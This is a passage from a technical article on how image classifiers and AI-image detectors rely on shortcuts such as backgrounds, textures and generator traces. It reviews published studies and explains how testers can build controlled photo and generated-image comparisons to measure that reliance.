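Partly generated photographs are an even better test because they contain both kinds of evidence, like the picture of a naked person beside a clothed one. When half of the image was generated, Corvi's average precision was 6.1. A random ranking would have scored about 5, since the test had 300 altered photographs and 6,000 real ones. After retraining, Corvi scored 97.5, and the aligned detector rose from 49.7 to 99.7. The features already contained the evidence before retraining, but the negative weights cancelled it.

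The method will miss a fake whose traces resemble nothing in its training data, so Rajan and Lee limit their aim to known families of generators. The method also doesn't address shortcuts on the fake side. The retrained Corvi still tends to classify enlarged photographs as fake. The accuracy of a version for GAN images fell from almost 100% to 87% on two test sets whose "real" images came from a video game.

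Evidence of realness can also survive as an encoded absence, a unit that is more active when a given concept is not in the image. Suppose a unit *a* is 1 when an image has a certain compression trace and 0 otherwise. A later unit can compute max(0, 1 − a), which is 1 when the trace is missing. If the trace is typical of real images, a positive weight on this later unit makes the trace's absence count towards "fake", and Stay-Positive allows that. Rajan and Lee describe this case hypothetically, but they suspect something similar happened when they trained a whole network under the constraint, because accuracy on real images fell. They therefore retrain only the last layer.

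### SimLBR: anything not clearly real is fake

Dhakal and colleagues argue that a detector should learn a tight boundary around real images and label everything outside it fake by default. Their reason is that generators change every few months, while real photographs change slowly as cameras improve.

Their method, SimLBR, starts from the frozen features of DINOv3, a large network trained on images without labels. Every fake training example is a blend of a real image's features, R, and a fake image's features, F:

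blend = αR + (1 − α)F, with α chosen at random between 0.5 and 0.8.

A small network then learns to classify unblended real images as real and all blends as fake. Even a blend that is four-fifths real counts as fake, so the decision boundary must lie close to the real images.

The worked example shows why this could change the fallback output. The hardest blend has t = 0.2 and d = 0.8, while a real image has t = 0 and d = 1. If the blend must score 4 and the real image −4, the smallest feature weights are 20 for *t* and −20 for *d*, with a bias of 16. The two methods then give these probabilities of "fake":

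| Image | t | d | Stay-Positive (8t − 4) | SimLBR (20t − 20d + 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake with familiar traces | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| Ordinary photograph | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Photograph with a generated part | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| Image with neither kind of evidence | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | over 0.99 |

The methods disagree only about the last row. SimLBR's actual classifier isn't linear, so the numbers are only an illustration, but the direction matches what Dhakal and colleagues intended.

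Their results on Chameleon show the effect of blending most clearly. Trained on ProGAN fakes without blending, the same small network caught 7.2% of the fakes and labelled 99.0% of real images correctly. With blending, it caught 75.8% of the fakes and labelled 90.7% of real images correctly, so detections and false alarms both rose roughly tenfold. At these rates, if 1% of the images on a platform were fake, more than nine in ten of the network's "fake" labels would be wrong with or without blending. Chameleon is deliberately hard, so the error rates on ordinary images may be lower.

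Blending helped less in other conditions. When the training fakes came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the network without blending caught 89% of Chameleon's fakes. Blending raised this to 93% but lowered accuracy on real images from 87% to 80%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. With features from DINOv2, the previous version of the network, blending didn't improve results overall. Dhakal and colleagues suspect that points between two images are less meaningful in the older feature space. The method evidently depends on good features, as Ojha's did.

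On GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators, SimLBR trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 94.5%, compared with 86.9% for the best earlier method in the paper. On the benchmark's only GAN, SimLBR scored 88% and that earlier method scored 67%. Five of the GenImage generators work in a compressed space like LDM's, and they allow a rough comparison of the two sides of the dispute. On these five, the Stay-Positive version of Corvi scored 99.0 to 99.8% and SimLBR scored 91.7 to 98.3%. The detectors had different training data and features, so the gap doesn't measure the choice of fallback alone, but it fits the expectation that Stay-Positive is stronger on the family it was built for. Rajan and Lee did not test Stay-Positive on GenImage's other three generators.

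SimLBR's design allows false alarms on unusual real images. Dhakal and colleagues assume that the distribution of real images is fairly stable and leave other cases to future work. That assumption is doubtful for a platform that receives screenshots, scans, drawings and heavily edited photographs. Such images would be the best test of whether SimLBR is a default detector, because high accuracy on unseen generators could also come from features that pick up a wider range of generator traces.

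### Training on real images only

If a detector should model real images, it might not need any fakes in training. Dhakal and colleagues tested this idea with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around examples of a single class. It did much worse than SimLBR on the same DINOv3 features. They explain that modern fakes often lie so close to real images in this feature space that a boundary around the real images also includes the fakes.

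In *RealNet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues had more success with different features. They trained a network to remove noise from photographs, and used what it removed from an image to describe the image's noise. This description contains little information about the subject of the picture. The method compresses it to a list of 64 numbers, then adds random noise to the list to create an imitation fake. A small classifier learns to separate the original lists from the altered ones.

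RealNet averaged 89.5% accuracy over 17 generators, compared with 85.0% for the best of the other detectors in the paper. It scored only 69.8% on ProGAN, where most detectors trained on ProGAN fakes scored nearly 100%. Random noise evidently doesn't imitate every generator's traces, and RealNet couldn't learn the missing ones because it was trained without fakes. The paper gives one accuracy figure per generator for real and fake images combined, so it doesn't show how often RealNet mistakes real images for fakes or fakes for real images.

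## Testing with photographs that separate the target from its usual surroundings

In ordinary photographs, the most likely shortcut is often the setting, because objects tend to appear in the same few places, such as boats on water, polar bears on snow and trains on tracks. People can see this shortcut, unlike the traces that identify an AI-generated image, which are usually invisible to them. Testers can measure how much a classifier relies on the setting by using photographs that separate it from the target.

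### Four kinds of photograph

Suppose that almost all the nudes in a filter's training set are in bedrooms, while the safe pictures come from elsewhere. Let *t* be 1 if a picture contains a naked body, and let *s* be 1 if it shows a bedroom. The scores 8t − 4, 8s − 4 and 4t + 4s − 4 fit typical training images equally well, but they lead to different probabilities of "target" on other pictures:

| Photograph | Uses only the body (8t − 4) | Uses only the bedroom (8s − 4) | Uses both (4t + 4s − 4) |
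|---|---|---|---|
| Naked person in a bedroom | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Naked person in a forest | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Empty bedroom | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Empty forest | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The photographs of nudes in forests show how much nudity the filter will miss outside bedrooms, and those of empty bedrooms show how often it will block a picture because of the furniture. Comparing these with the other two rows shows how much a naked body raises the score in each setting.

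The tester can search for such photographs or make them by editing. Found photographs look natural, but nudes in forests may also differ from nudes in bedrooms in lighting, pose or distance from the camera. Editing keeps the body the same but can leave visible seams. Pasting the body into a different bedroom is a useful control, because any drop in the score there probably comes from the editing.

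The new setting matters too. If forests are common in the safe training pictures, moving a body from a bedroom to a forest changes the evidence for both classes at once, like swapping the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays. Using a third setting that is equally common in both classes would help separate these effects.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports results for all four combinations of bird and background using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP was right about most birds even on the wrong background, so the bird influenced it more than the background did. But without a third background, the results don't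 show whether water made CLIP more likely to label a bird "waterbird", land made it more likely to label one "landbird", or both.

### How many photographs a comparison needs

Suppose the filter catches 90% of nudes in bedrooms, and the tester wants to know whether it catches only 80% elsewhere. A standard formula for comparing two percentages, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of photographs needed in each group:

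n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% takes about 200 photographs of each kind, since n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196. The factor 7.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take about 680 photographs of each kind.

Edited photographs can reduce the number of photographs needed, because the same body appears in both settings. If moving the bodies to a new setting makes the filter miss 12% of them and catch another 2% that it had missed before, a little over 100 pairs are enough.

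The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. Twenty frames from one photo shoot share a person, a room and a camera, so they provide much less evidence than twenty separate pictures. A tester who picks out the worst of many settings should also repeat that comparison with new photographs, since the worst result is partly due to chance.

### Animals in front of new cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested animal recognition on photographs from camera traps, which biologists leave in one place to photograph whatever passes. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. The researchers trained a network on images from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken at those places on other days and at nine new places in the region.

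The network mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from familiar places and 41% of those from new ones. The test somewhat favoured the network, because the researchers had used pictures from another new place to decide when to stop training. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

Beery and colleagues then trained and tested a network on pictures cropped to the animal. The error rate fell to 8% in familiar places and 20% in new ones, so it was still more than twice as high in new places. The background therefore can't fully explain the gap, unless the little that remained inside the crops was enough to cause it. New places also differ in cameras, angles and lighting. The test used over 23,000 images from new places, but these came from only nine places, which is a small sample for estimating how a network would do in another.

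### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Editing gives more control over the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and combined them with new backgrounds. Two of the networks they tested were ResNet-50s, a common convolutional design. One had trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and the other on only the nine broad ones:

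| Test image | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background with the object covered up | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The second row controls for the effect of editing. The network with 1,000 classes lost about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but it lost 14 of those points even when the new background came from the right class. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance on the background by the gap between the second and third rows, which is 6.0 points for this network and 14.3 for the one with nine classes. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across all the networks trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 across those trained on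 the nine classes.

In a preliminary experiment, Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that the larger training set or the greater number of classes made the difference, even though the result fits the earlier argument that more classes leave fewer usable shortcuts.

The paper also reports a search for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a network choose the background's class over the object's. This worst case is a poor guide to ordinary photographs, but it matters for a filter that people are trying to evade. The paper estimates that networks need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This estimate is probably too high, because it includes every object that the network classifies correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly on a random background, and the editing will have caused some of those errors.

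How much a network appears to need its backgrounds also depends on what replaces them. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, replaced the backgrounds in VOC12, another photograph collection. Accuracy dropped from 95% to 75% with a white background and to 46% with a texture.

Sehwag and colleagues also covered the objects in 31,801 ImageNet photographs with white patches and tested 32 networks on the results. A small network named the missing object correctly in 0.9% of the pictures, and a very large one trained on about a billion images did so in 5.9%. Both figures are low, but random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. The stronger networks also did better when the background was missing. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern, so a network can extract more information from the background and still depend on it less. Testers therefore need both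 photographs of the scene without the object and photographs of the object in a new scene.

### Five per cent of the pixels

*Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* removes much more of each image. The researchers took networks trained on whole CIFAR-10 images and, for each image, repeatedly hid the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence in its own answer, until only 5% of the pixels remained. One network scored 92.5% on these remnants, the same as on whole images. Four people averaged 19.2% on similar remnants, where guessing would give 10%.

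The result shows that a few pixels are enough for the network to classify an image, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the rest. Those pixels were also much less useful to a second network with the same design, which classified a set of remnants with only 25.8% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the first.

The high accuracy of new networks trained on the remaining pixels, mentioned earlier, is hard to interpret because the original network's answer guided the choice of pixels, so their arrangement could itself reveal the class. A control with randomly chosen pixels avoids this problem. When tested on a random 5% of each image's pixels, networks trained on whole images did no better than guessing, while networks trained on similarly reduced images reached 50 to 54% accuracy, five times the guessing rate. This second result is the safer estimate of how much a few scattered pixels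 reveal about the class.

On ImageNet, the selected pixels tended to be near the edges of the picture. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a panda they included bamboo. This method is good for finding possible shortcuts, which the tester can then check with photographs of empty plates and of pandas without bamboo.

### When there are two shortcuts

Tests that change one thing at a time can miss a serious problem. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a test in which a network has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each training image also contains a background and a second object, each of which matches the vehicle in 95% of the images. For example, a hatchback might stand in an alley beside a fire hydrant, and a truck on a forest road beside a cow.

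An ordinary network scored 97.6% on images with the same mix as the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was mismatched and by 11.2 points when only the object was mismatched. When both were mismatched, it fell by 69.2 points to 28.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

For example, suppose the vehicle adds 1 to the score for the right class, while the background and the object each add 2 if they match and subtract 2 if they don't. With one mismatch, the score is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the answer is still right. With two, the score is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, and the answer is wrong. Such a classifier relies mainly on the surroundings but passes any test that changes only the background or only the object. For the nudity filter, the tester should therefore include some nudes with no bedroom, bed or dim lighting.

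Li and colleagues also found that removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Their training method gave extra weight to the groups of images on which the network did worst. When the method had labels only for the backgrounds, the drop in accuracy from a mismatched background shrank from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the drop from a mismatched object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels only for the objects, the drop from a mismatched object almost vanished, but the drop from a mismatched background rose from 14.6 to 31.4. With both kinds of label, the drop when both were mismatched was 16.4 points. After trying to remove one shortcut, a tester should therefore repeat the tests for all the others.

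The same paper describes a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the test images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Some of that drop could be due to the watermark covering the object. The rise in the average predicted probability of "carton", from 0.07% to about 7.6%, is better evidence of the shortcut, because covering an object should not particularly favor that class.

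The evidence that removing one shortcut strengthens others is much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars, where the changes were large. Li and colleagues count several methods as having strengthened the watermark shortcut on ImageNet because the watermark raised those methods' accuracy on cartons by 32 points, compared with 30 for ordinary training. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so a 2-point difference is one image.

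### Texture or shape

A classifier can also rely on the wrong feature of the target itself. Robert Geirhos and co-workers made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly classified these images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

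Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the method. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline. The textures covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class a larger share of the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

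Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories, and showed the results to networks and 20 people. They blurred away fine texture while mostly keeping edges, removed colour, or cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling nine large pieces mainly disrupts an object's overall shape, while shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up the shapes of its parts.

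A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when the texture was weak and 83% after the coarse shuffle, but only 28% after the fine one. After the fine shuffle, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%, so the network's design alone does not explain the weakness. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape, or the shapes of parts.

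This is good evidence that the networks can classify photographs without much texture, but the comparison between texture and shape is uneven. By the paper's measures, the texture filter left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Stronger blurring might have produced a larger drop. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had already classified with high confidence.

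The two experiments also measure different things. Putting cues in conflict tests which one is stronger, while removing a cue tests whether the others are enough. A network could choose texture over shape in a conflict and still recognise most objects when texture is weakened. The original finding still describes how those networks classified those images, but it doesn't establish that they depend on texture in ordinary photographs.

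Texture may also be a legitimate cue rather than a shortcut. Stripes are a fair reason to call an animal a zebra, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than networks for everyday photographs do. Whichever side is right about ImageNet, relying on skin texture is a fault in a nudity filter only because harmless pictures have it too.

### Vision-language models

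Most of these results come from networks trained on a fixed list of labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested CLIP-type models with unedited photographs in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). Their test, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, each in a common and a less common setting. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

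These gaps partly reflect how the researchers built the test. They used that same model to choose the animals and settings, and kept those where its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between the two settings. With about 160 photographs per animal in the common setting and 130 in the other, chance alone could often produce a gap of that size at 80% accuracy. That model's accuracy fell by 30.2 points overall, compared with 22 to 24 for three others with the same design but different training data, so the results for the other models are a better guide to how much the setting affects accuracy.

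All the other CLIP models also lost accuracy in the less common settings, by 9 to 24 points. Larger models and those trained on carefully filtered data generally lost less, but more training data alone didn't reliably help. Networks trained on ImageNet lost 8 to 20 points. Wang and colleagues describe them as more robust on this test, as one would expect, since it was designed around CLIP's weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on another set of misleading images, where CLIP did better than linear classifiers. CLIP did worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with writing inside the picture.

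Wang and colleagues also tested two early chat models that accept images, giving them 20 possible answers per picture. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 40.1% to 30.1%. These drops are smaller in percentage points than those of most CLIP models, but LLaVA-1.5 lost a quarter of its correct answers, so it is hard to call robust.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that the drops in accuracy on CounterAnimal show reliance on backgrounds. Their method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time from CLIP, and records how much the match with the predicted label weakens. If the most important patches lie mainly outside the animal, they attribute the error to the background. CLIP was wrong on 32.1% of the photographs in common settings and 46.6% of those in less common settings, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those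 errors, respectively, were attributed to the background. Background errors therefore account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

The objection is reasonable because found photographs can differ in pose and distance as well as place. But the method probably underestimates the background's effect. If CLIP can barely tell a jaguar from a cheetah, a little grass may decide the answer even though most of the evidence for "cheetah" comes from the animal. Testing this requires changing the grass while keeping the animal the same.

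Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. Some classes hardly changed, while others lost more than 50 points. The settings also biased CLIP's answers towards particular objects. According to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, railway tracks led CLIP to answer "locomotive", "bullet train" or "freight car" whatever object was on them. The researchers compared the edited pictures only with unedited ones, so the editing itself may have caused some of the drop. However, 41 people rated how well the editing preserved the objects, giving an average of 4.86 out of 5.

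Object size mattered even more. When the researchers shrank the objects within the picture, one CLIP model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors they attributed to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. All 18 models they tested, including recent ones, showed the same effect to some degree. A tester should therefore keep the target the same size in every setting, then repeat the comparison with small targets.

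None of these experiments includes the large chat models of 2026, which may do considerably better. But CLIP-type models as recent as 2025 still make errors because of the background, and greater size alone hasn't removed the problem. Many filters use such models to compute features, so a model's robustness before further training doesn't guarantee that the finished filter will be robust.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) found that a CLIP model trained further on ImageNet had learned to associate firemen with fire trucks. The model recognised every peafowl in 1,000 computer-generated pictures. But when the researchers asked the image generator for "firemen and a peafowl", the model labelled 93% of the pictures "fire truck". Some of these pictures may have contained a truck even though the prompt didn't mention one. If most did not, the extra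 training had made the model rely on firemen so heavily that it mislabelled pictures in which a peafowl was clearly visible.

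## Testing with pictures made by text-to-image models

Combinations that expose a shortcut, such as boats in fields or naked people in forests, are uncommon, so photographs of them are hard to collect in large numbers. A text-to-image model can supply these pictures quickly because it generates them from written descriptions, called prompts. The tester writes prompts that vary the target and the setting independently, generates the pictures, asks people to check what each one shows, and then runs the classifier on them.

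### Writing prompts and checking labels

Suppose a boat classifier was trained on pictures of boats on lakes, with pictures of fields without boats as its default class. A tester could start with the prompt "a photograph of a rowing boat in a grassy field, overcast light", then write versions that change the setting, leave out the boat, or do both, keeping the rest of the wording the same.

Generated pictures can easily differ in ways other than the one being tested. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a generator to repaint the backgrounds of Waterbirds pictures for training. One of its water prompts asks for a misty lake at sunrise, while its land prompts ask for crisp daylight or dappled sunlight. This variety is useful in training, but in a test it would be unclear whether the water or the mist had changed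 the classifier's answer.

A prompt should also describe what is in the picture, not what is missing, because "no boat" may well produce a boat. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) similarly advise their automated tester, when editing pictures, to ask for one thing to replace another rather than for something to be removed.

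At least two people should then record whether each picture shows a boat and where, without seeing the prompt or the classifier's answer. They need to check every picture, because checking only the classifier's apparent mistakes would remove the generator's errors from the failures but leave them among the successes.

Generated pictures are cheap. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports paying about $310 for 3,880 of them, or 8 cents each. At that price, the pictures for the design below would cost $96.

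### Boats on lakes, in fields and in halls

Two settings, like the land and water in Waterbirds, aren't enough to tell which class a setting is evidence for, so this design adds a third, an exhibition hall.

Let *b*, *w* and *f* be 1 if a picture shows a boat, a lake or a field, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The middle columns of the table give the probability of "boat" from three possible classifiers. The last column gives invented results for a fourth classifier on the pictures that remained after the label check, out of 200 per row.

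| Picture | Uses only the boat (8b − 4) | Uses only the lake (8w − 4) | Uses only the field (4 − 8f) | Labelled "boat" (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 181 of 190 (95%) |
| Boat in a field | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 72 of 160 (45%) |
| Boat in a hall | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 135 of 180 (75%) |
| Empty lake | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 88 of 196 (45%) |
| Empty field | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4 of 198 (2%) |
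| Empty hall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 33 of 194 (17%) |

Adding a boat raises the share of pictures labelled "boat" by 50 percentage points on a lake, 43 in a field and 58 in a hall. By the standard set out earlier, the invented classifier has learned a good deal about boats. It labels most empty halls "no boat", so it isn't a pure default detector.

The classifier also uses both settings. Compared with an empty hall, an empty lake raises the share by 28 points and an empty field lowers it by 15. It would miss more than half of the boats in fields and find boats on nearly half of the empty lakes. To check whether another large object would have the same effect as a boat, the tester could put a grand piano in the same three places.

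Two hundred pictures made from one prompt may all show much the same boat, so it is better to use 20 wordings, with ten pictures from each, and to use the same 20 wordings in every setting.

### Searching for shortcuts nobody suspected

The boat design tests only a shortcut that the tester already has in mind. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) automated the search for other shortcuts. They generated pictures of one class from a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and collected the ones that a ResNet-50 misclassified. They then captioned these pictures with a captioning model and used the captions as new prompts. If a new prompt produced more failures than the neutral one, something in the caption probably contributed to them.

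The network misclassified 0.48% of the fly pictures generated from the neutral prompt and 4.11% of those generated from a prompt for a fly on a flower. It labelled flies "bee" about 500 times as often with the flower prompt as with the neutral one. For crayfish, the failure rate rose from 0.93% with the neutral prompt to 6.31% with a prompt for crayfish in a net, and "chainlink fence" became a common wrong label.

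Despite the factor of 500, the network labelled only 0.72% of flies on flowers "bee". Some of the failures may be generator errors. Wiles and colleagues estimate that the generator produces the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is higher than either neutral failure rate above.

The generator might also have drawn flies on flowers that looked more like bees. To check whether the results depended on one generator, the researchers made 30 pictures per prompt with DALL-E 2, and the number of flies labelled "bee" rose from zero to nine. With 30 photographs per query from Google, that number rose only from zero to two, which could easily be chance. The number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" rose from zero to four when they were in nets, which is slightly better evidence.

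A search can also miss the worst cases. For Persian cats, this search found that a green background increased confusion with snow leopards, but it missed snow, which increased the confusion five times as much.

In the newer system by Li and colleagues, a language model runs the search. It proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and predicts which new pictures will score high or low. If the predictions are poor, it revises its explanation. A full run costs about $3. Li and colleagues built 130 test models with known cues, and the system's explanations predicted those models' scores better than those from simpler automated methods. The system also reported that a CLIP model relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

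The pedestrian result is more worrying than the teacher result. A classroom is fair evidence for "teacher", because a teacher outside one looks like anyone else, but a pedestrian is recognizable anywhere. Every picture in the system's final check contains the target, with or without the suspected cue, so the check can't show whether an empty classroom would be enough for the label "teacher". The pictures of empty lakes do test whether a setting is enough on its own.

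The system had particular trouble with interchangeable cues. It identified both cues in four of the five models that needed the two together, but in only one of the five where either cue was enough. UrbanCars showed that a classifier with two such shortcuts can easily pass a test.

### Keeping only the failures

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to combine 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. The pictures included a bench in a swimming pool and a backpack in a wheat field. One CLIP model recognised 94 to 96% of the objects in the full collection, compared with 75% in ordinary ImageNet photographs, so most of the unusual combinations were evidently not hard for it.

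The published test set gives a very different impression because Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that four networks had all misclassified. Human checks reduced these to 4,835. On this set, another CLIP model scored 22%, and a ResNet-101 scored 13%, down from 68% on ImageNet. These scores show that networks share many mistakes, but not how often a new background causes one.

As a control, the researchers selected shared failures from ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, and the second CLIP model scored only 11% on those. Selecting failures is therefore enough to lower accuracy sharply, even without generated backgrounds.

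The chat model LLaVA scored 50%, but it chose between only two answers, the right one and the wrong one that CLIP had rated most likely, so guessing would also give 50%.

A tester who wants an error rate should report it over all correctly labelled pictures, not just the hard ones. As with photographs, if a search picks out a prompt because the classifier fails on many of its pictures, the prompt needs a second test on new pictures.

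Automatic label checks can cause the opposite error. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) compared such checks with human labels. A check based on CLIP removed 90% of the pictures that no longer showed the intended object, but it also removed 36% of the good ones. The good pictures it removed tended to be difficult, so removing them made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. A check that also compared each picture's features with those of the unaltered version removed 88% of the bad pictures and only 12% of the good ones.

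The same study tested more than 40 networks on 192,168 generated pictures, with 14 changes of style or weather at five strengths. The networks' ranking sometimes depended on how strong the change was. One transformer did better than its competitors on pictures with a light painting style but worse when the style was strong. A test with only heavy snow or fog could therefore favour the wrong classifier.

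### Traces of generation

Generated pictures contain faint traces that detectors of AI-generated images use, and these traces can also influence a classifier. Suppose they lower the score of a perfect boat detector, 8b − 4, by 5. A generated boat then gets a 27% probability of "boat" whether it is in a field or on a lake. A tester who tried only the field might wrongly attribute the low probability to the background.

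As a control, testers can also generate scenes like those in the training data, here boats on lakes and empty fields, and compare the classifier's results on them with its results on real photographs of the same scenes. If it detects the boat in 95% of the generated lake scenes and 96% of the photographed ones, traces left by the image generator probably have little effect.

A comparison should use only generated pictures or only real ones. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports that a skin classifier recognised 98.8% of real melanomas but only 83% of generated ones. The harmless moles were real photographs in both tests. Perhaps some generated melanomas did not look like melanomas, or traces left by the generator pushed the scores towards "benign". Dermatologists could test the first explanation by labelling the pictures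 without knowing which were generated. Generated moles would help test the second, because if it is right, they should get lower melanoma scores than real moles.

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) tested directly for generator traces. They automatically captioned photographs from 15 ImageNet classes, had a language model change one thing in each caption, and edited the photographs to match. As a control, they also passed the photographs through the same generator with the captions unchanged.

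| Test images | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 56.3% |
| Regenerated without a change | 79.9% | 55.9% |
| One random word of the caption replaced | 78.8% | 50.1% |
| One chosen feature changed | 74.0% | 48.3% |

Regeneration alone made almost no difference, so traces probably don't explain the ResNet-50's drop in the last row. This is less clear for CLIP, because random replacements account for 6 of the 8 points it lost. Those replacements also changed the content, so the drop could come from the content or from the editing. The unedited copies are also much closer to the original photographs than the edited pictures are, and may contain weaker traces.

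Label errors could explain some of the ResNet-50's drop, which was only 5.8 points. Human reviewers found the original label still plausible for 95%, but not all, of a sample of 50 edited pictures. For example, one edit to a picture labelled "space bar" turned the typewriter into a stapler.

Results from *GenSyn10* (2026) also suggest that traces need not spoil a test. Its 60,000 pictures come from three generators and cover the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained only on real CIFAR-10 photographs reached up to 96.86% accuracy on them. However, the pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and shrinking a picture that much may remove many of the traces.

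Generated pictures can also be easier to classify than photographs. The ResNet-50 misclassified 0.48% of generated flies but 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical examples. A low error rate on generated pictures therefore does not guarantee a low one on photographs, even when traces have no effect.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) proved in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that if real and generated images don't overlap, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on one kind and nearly always wrong on the other. Using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs, they constructed a classifier with error rates of 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training did not produce a gap like this. Among the normally trained networks they tested, those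 that made more errors on generated images also tended to make more errors on real ones.

### Concepts the generator can't draw

Text-to-image models often draw worst the combinations that testers most need, because their training data also contains few examples of them. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found over 247,000 types of failure in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and linked them to scarce training data.

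Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, report that 93% of pictures generated from neutral prompts passed an automatic check, compared with 80% for objects "in the grass" and 60% for objects "in the water". Part of this difference is because the check was stricter for pictures with a setting, which had to show both the object and the setting. Still, a tester should report how many pictures pass in each row of the design, because the boats in fields that pass may be the easiest to draw and also the easiest to recognise.

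In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that image generators leave out or overuse. They took 10,000 captioned web pictures and used each of four generators to make a new picture from every caption. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits image features into separate concepts, to measure how strongly each of 32,000 concepts appeared in the real and generated pictures.

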